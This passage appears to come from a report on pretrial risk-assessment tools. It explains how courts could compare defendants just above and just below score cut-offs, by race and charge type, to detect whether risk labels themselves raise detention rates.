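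A court can look for these effects without a new experiment. It can compare people just above and just below each cut-off, as Albright did, and repeat the comparison for each race and type of charge. If judges detain people just above a cut-off much more often than people just below it, the label or the recommendation attached to it is probably responsible, because the two groups' risks are almost the same. As with recalibration, a small county would probably have to pool its records with those of other counties.
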